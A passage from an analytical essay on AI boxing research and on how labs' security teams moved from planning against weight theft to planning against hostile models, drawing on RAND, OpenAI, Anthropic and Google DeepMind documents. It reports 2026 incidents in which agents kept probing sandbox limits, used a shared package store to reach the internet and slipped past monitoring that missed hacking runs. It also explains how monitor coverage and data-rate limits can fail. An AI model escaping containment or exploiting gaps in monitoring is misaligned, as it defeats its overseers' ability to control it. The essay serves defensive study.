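Continued boxing research is more likely to have helped with the ideas that the papers left vague. The requirement that tests cannot affect one another was correct, but it was too general to show an engineer that a shared package store could violate it. A team that had built a prototype container and invited people to attack it would very likely have faced this problem within a few years, because almost any practical container needs a way to install software. The team might then have published a specific rule, such as giving each test its own store or making a shared store read-only. OpenAI might still have ignored the rule, but the people who noticed the message board in May could have cited it.

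Configuration errors may be the strongest evidence that the missing container would have helped. Babcock and colleagues wanted scripts that automatically assemble existing software into a box, which would leave engineers fewer settings to get wrong. Testing that the box was offline before each exercise would probably have caught Irregular's mistake, and writing such a test requires no advance in theory. But even a good toolkit could not have helped in July 2026, when the British institute chose to allow internet access.

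Semantic tripwires, which monitor a model's reasoning, became practical only when language models began to write out that reasoning. Researchers working on boxes from 2018 to 2021 could have planned for this kind of monitoring, but they would have had very little to test it on. By July 2026 OpenAI was already using such monitors, and the failure lay in its choice of which runs to monitor.

Both new rows are about staff procedures rather than computing. The 30-minute rule sets out what staff should do when they are unsure, and a safety case requires somebody to argue that a training run is safe before it starts. The boxing writers thought hard about whether a gatekeeper would let an AI out, but much less about an on-call engineer who sees an odd alarm during a test and has to decide whether to stop expensive work. Practical experience with containers might have drawn their attention to that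 decision. OpenAI could equally have learned how to prepare for it from hospitals, airlines or its own security staff, who already had procedures for ordinary intrusions.

OpenAI says that its earlier models usually stopped when they reached a sandbox's limits, whereas the long-running model kept looking for a way through. A boundary that was adequate for the earlier models could therefore become inadequate within a few months, even without years of neglect. Babcock and colleagues had expected developers to accept only measures that burdened them little. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI accepted a 20% monitoring overhead and weeks of lost training, but only after it had suffered a break-in and could no longer rule that its model's hacking ability was safe.

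## Security teams: whom they hired and which threats they planned for

Until about 2025, security teams at the leading labs planned mainly for theft. The plans they published in 2023 and 2024 were mostly about stopping people from copying a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. In September 2023, Anthropic identified the risk of a model escaping during internal use, but put off most of the defences against it. Labs seem to have been slow to plan for hostile models, but it is much harder to show that the decline of boxing research caused the delay.

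### Early warnings of a shortage

Zabel and Muehlhauser, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, warned in 2019 that efforts to reduce global catastrophic risks had too few security specialists. Open Philanthropy had been looking since February 2018 for a full-time expert to help the organisations it funded, without success. Senior people in the field told them it was a seller's market. Good candidates could often choose jobs running large teams, with six- or seven-figure pay, and an unusual post at a grant-maker would do less for their careers. Open Philanthropy also knew too little about the field to judge candidates easily.

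Zabel and Muehlhauser guessed that there was demand for about 3 to 15 security specialists focused on catastrophic risk, mostly for work on AI. They thought it more likely than not that demand would pass 25 within ten years, and plausible that it would pass 75. The figures cover only these jobs, so they don't indicate how large a lab's whole security team should have been.

They had in mind states and other outsiders who might steal AI technology, then deploy it carelessly or speed up a race. They hoped that a security specialist who understood AI safety would help a lab take accidents more seriously, but they did not suggest that the security team might have to defend the lab against its own model. They thanked staff at OpenAI and at Yudkowsky's institute for feedback, so they probably did not omit this for lack of readers who knew about boxing.

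In 2022, when Anthropic already had a security team and was hiring, the argument was still mostly about theft. But one member of the team also warned publicly against relying on a Docker container to isolate a code-writing model of uncertain ability. So at least one person on a lab's security team was thinking of the model as a possible attacker before labs sold agents. Anthropic still launched Claude Code in 2025 with permission prompts and no sandbox.

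In April 2023 the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours added information security to its priority career paths. Its article *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* (2023) referred readers to the 2019 warning. *Existential cybersecurity risks and AI* (2023), a research agenda from later that year, included "containment failure" of a misaligned model among its cybersecurity threats. It noted that no model was publicly known to have the relevant abilities as of August 2023.

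### What the record shows about hiring

The labs' security documents give no appointment dates or team sizes, and little about employees' previous jobs. They do show that some people or posts were in place by a certain date.

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) lists nine contributors, including Matthew Knight, then the company's head of security. Knight had also co-written the 2021 Codex paper, which described OpenAI's gVisor sandbox for model-written code. OpenAI therefore had a senior security specialist with some connection to sandboxing at least five years before the Hugging Face break-in.

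Anthropic had a chief information security officer by September 2023, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) gives that officer a role in an emergency procedure. If a model turned out during training to have passed the next danger threshold, staff would lock down its weights, and the officer and the chief executive would meet to decide whether to delete the weights.

Security specialists helped write Google DeepMind's safety plan. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* lists Four Flynn, who leads security at the lab, and Raluca Ada Popa, a computer-security researcher, as co-authors. They worked with a team of mostly alignment researchers, the kind of collaboration Babcock and colleagues had wanted in 2017.

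There is less evidence of people moving from safety into security. One reader of Zabel and Muehlhauser's article replied that it had prompted them to apply for a six-month rotation as a security engineer at Google, which was due to start the following Tuesday. A member of Anthropic's security team in 2022 had earlier worked as a security engineer and then spent a couple of years on nuclear and biological risks. Neither case shows how common such moves were.

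Old job postings would be better evidence. If a lab asked for experience with malware analysis or sandbox escapes, that would suggest it expected hostile code inside its systems. A posting that mentioned only access management and foreign espionage would suggest the lab expected theft. OpenAI advertised security jobs alongside its 2024 account but did not describe their duties there.

### Planning for thieves

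The research organisation RAND published the most detailed guide to the theft problem, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). It identifies 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords and bribing employees to a military takeover of the building. The methods fall into nine categories, none of which has the model itself as the attacker. The report also proposes five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable class of attacker. RAND says the work drew on interviews with 32 experts, including eight senior information-security staff from leading AI companies.

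This was partly a choice of scope, since Nevo and colleagues set out only to protect weights. They also consulted people who knew the boxing debate well. Their acknowledgments name Paul Christiano, who had argued about WebGPT's web access in 2022, and Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, as well as the security chiefs of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Theft was also a real problem, since by their count at least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly.

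Labs had not finished preparing even for the theft of model weights. Nevo and colleagues listed eight urgent measures, such as reducing the number of people with access to the weights and setting up insider-threat programmes to detect employees who misuse their access. Most were feasible within about a year, but the leading companies had not fully adopted them. Too few staff or too little willingness to slow down research might explain this, but a shortage of ideas cannot.

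OpenAI described its own security measures in June 2024, about a week after the RAND report. The company called unreleased weights "paramount to protect". Reading stored weights required approval from more than one person, and that approval expired unless renewed. Programs in the research environment could contact only approved internet addresses. OpenAI used gVisor for some higher-risk tasks and hired an outside firm to attack the system.

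Most of these measures would also have limited a hostile model, but OpenAI did not list a hostile model among its threats. It had even connected GPT-4 to the service that controlled staff access, where the model suggested which permissions a person needed. The only danger OpenAI mentioned was that GPT-4 might suggest the wrong permission, and it had people approve the requests to catch such errors.

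#### Why stopping a thief may not stop a model

One of the longer-term measures in the RAND report is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the network that holds the weights. This helps the defender because weights are very large. If they take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and the limit is 1 million bits per second, copying them out would take 8 million seconds, a little over three months, and somebody would probably notice. But the limit would do little to stop a model from attacking another company if the attack required only a short command, since 1,000 bytes would get through in 8 milliseconds.

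The list of approved addresses has a similar weakness. An internal package store makes sense as a defence against theft, because fewer machines then need their own route to the internet. But models running inside the network have permission to use the store and share it with other models, which is how agents exploited it in 2026. A security team that planned only for thieves could have considered such a store an improvement.

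Other defences work against both threats. Nevo and colleagues also recommended completely isolated networks for training and research, and OpenAI moved its training offline after the 2026 break-in. If labs had followed this advice in 2024 to stop foreign spies, they would have closed much of the route that OpenAI's agents later used, even if they had read nothing about boxing.

### When labs began to plan for hostile models

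Anthropic's 2023 policy is an early case of a lab officially including a model's escape in its security planning. It defines "containment risks" as risks that come from merely possessing a powerful model. Its two examples are a thief using a stolen model to make weapons of mass destruction and a model escaping on its own during internal use. Anthropic thanked Christiano and the evaluation group ARC Evals, now METR, for their work on the framework and advice, so someone familiar with boxing helped shape at least one lab's plan.

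Most of the detailed containment measures were still about theft. Anthropic defined safety levels by what a model could do, and placed Claude 2, its best model then, at level 2. Anthropic thought a level 3 model would be unlikely to defeat even simple measures to stop it from stealing its own weights. A model could reach level 3 by completing at least half of a set of tasks that would each take a human expert about two to eight hours. Anthropic designed the test as an early warning, so a model needed to succeed only once in ten tries at each task. A model with a 10% chance of success on each try would pass a task about 65% of the time.

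Anthropic also committed in the policy to recording all internal use of level 3 models, including during training, and checking the records for unexpected attempts by a model to take real-world actions. For level 4, it sketched defences that would hold against a foreign state helped by employees and by the model itself, and alarms that would trigger a shutdown. These ideas are close to the control measures that labs discussed three years later. However, the commitment does not show that Anthropic built the monitoring system, and it explicitly presented the level 4 section as an early guess.

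Anthropic's revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect in October 2024. It defined "Security Standards" as measures against unauthorized access, theft or compromise by malicious actors. It mentioned an AI that tries to subvert its operators' goals only as an example of a future risk that might require changes.

In April 2025, Google DeepMind made the hostile model a separate planning problem. It sorted threats by whether a person or the AI had bad intentions, because the two require different defenses. DeepMind put theft of weights under misuse by people, and the model as an "untrusted insider" under misalignment. It acknowledged that the two categories could overlap, for example if a misaligned model recruited a criminal to help copy its weights.

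The company turned this into a more detailed plan about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes a roadmap for agents used inside Google. The roadmap adapts MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the methods human attackers use, so that staff can list what a hostile agent might try and rehearse their response. Trusted AI systems review an agent's reasoning and actions. The roadmap requires stronger checks as models become better at hiding their intentions or causing damage, and a monitor must step in before the most dangerous actions happen.

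DeepMind judges its monitoring by how much activity it covers, what share of bad behaviour it catches and how quickly staff respond. Good detection cannot make up for poor coverage. If a monitor covers 90% of activity and catches 80% of the bad behaviour in it, it catches 72% overall, assuming bad behaviour is spread evenly. Uneven coverage can be much worse, as OpenAI found when its monitoring missed the hacking tests.

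DeepMind had already used a prototype to review a million coding tasks after the fact. Most of the events it flagged came from agents misunderstanding a task or trying too hard to complete it, rather than from hostile intent. Planning for a hostile model was therefore useful even before anyone had caught one in these tasks.

By August 2026, OpenAI's security planning clearly included hostile models. The company described security as limiting what AI systems can reach or affect, and it expected models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. Serious alarms now go to the safety, security and research teams together. OpenAI's WebGPT team had already discussed the threat of hostile models in 2021.

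| Date | Lab | Main threat in its published plan | Place of a hostile model |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Theft of weights | Named as a risk; most defences left for more capable models |
| June 2024 | OpenAI | Theft of weights | Not named |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Theft or compromise by malicious actors | Example of a future risk |
| April 2025 | Google DeepMind | Misuse and misalignment, planned for separately | "Untrusted insider" |
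| June 2026 | Google DeepMind | Misaligned agents inside Google | Main subject |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Harmful or unauthorized actions by models | Main subject |

The table compares documents with different purposes, and a security team may plan for threats its employer does not disclose. The table is therefore better evidence of what labs thought important enough to explain than of what their staff knew.

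### Too few messengers, or a threat that came later

The evidence is weak that security teams focused on theft because boxing's decline left nobody to tell them about an adversary inside the system. Christiano contributed to Anthropic's framework and RAND's report, and OpenAI researchers had written about the danger. Security teams also already knew about adversaries inside an organisation, since insider-threat programmes exist to catch them. Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team, said in Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026) that his team borrows heavily from security's experience with malicious employees.

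Applying that experience to software still took work, because an agent can act faster than an employee and in many copies at once. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that a misaligned model inside a government agency can pose the same risk as a disloyal official, but that existing insider-risk programmes had not yet adapted. If so, the delay extended beyond AI companies to organisations with long experience of insider threats.

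The other explanation, which fits the dates better, is that theft was more urgent until models could attack the systems around them. In 2023 a state could already try to steal Claude 2, but the model could not realistically have copied its own weights out. A security chief with a small team would have been right to work on preventing theft first. By the spring of 2026 those priorities were out of date, because models had begun to find their own ways out of test environments.

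But defences take time to build, so a lab cannot safely wait until the threat arrives. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that adequate security for level 4 would probably need new research and "multiple years of advance planning". OpenAI's agents reached the internet 32 months later. In 2023, labs may have been right to assign most security staff to preventing theft, but a few people could have started on the harder problem.

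Security teams might have got that help from AI control research if it had started earlier. Shah and Flynn thank Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which shows a link between control researchers and DeepMind's security plan. The roadmap's monitors required capable language models, but a catalogue of what a hostile program might try inside a lab could have been written without them. MITRE's catalogue of human attackers' methods had been public since 2015, two years before the container project stopped.
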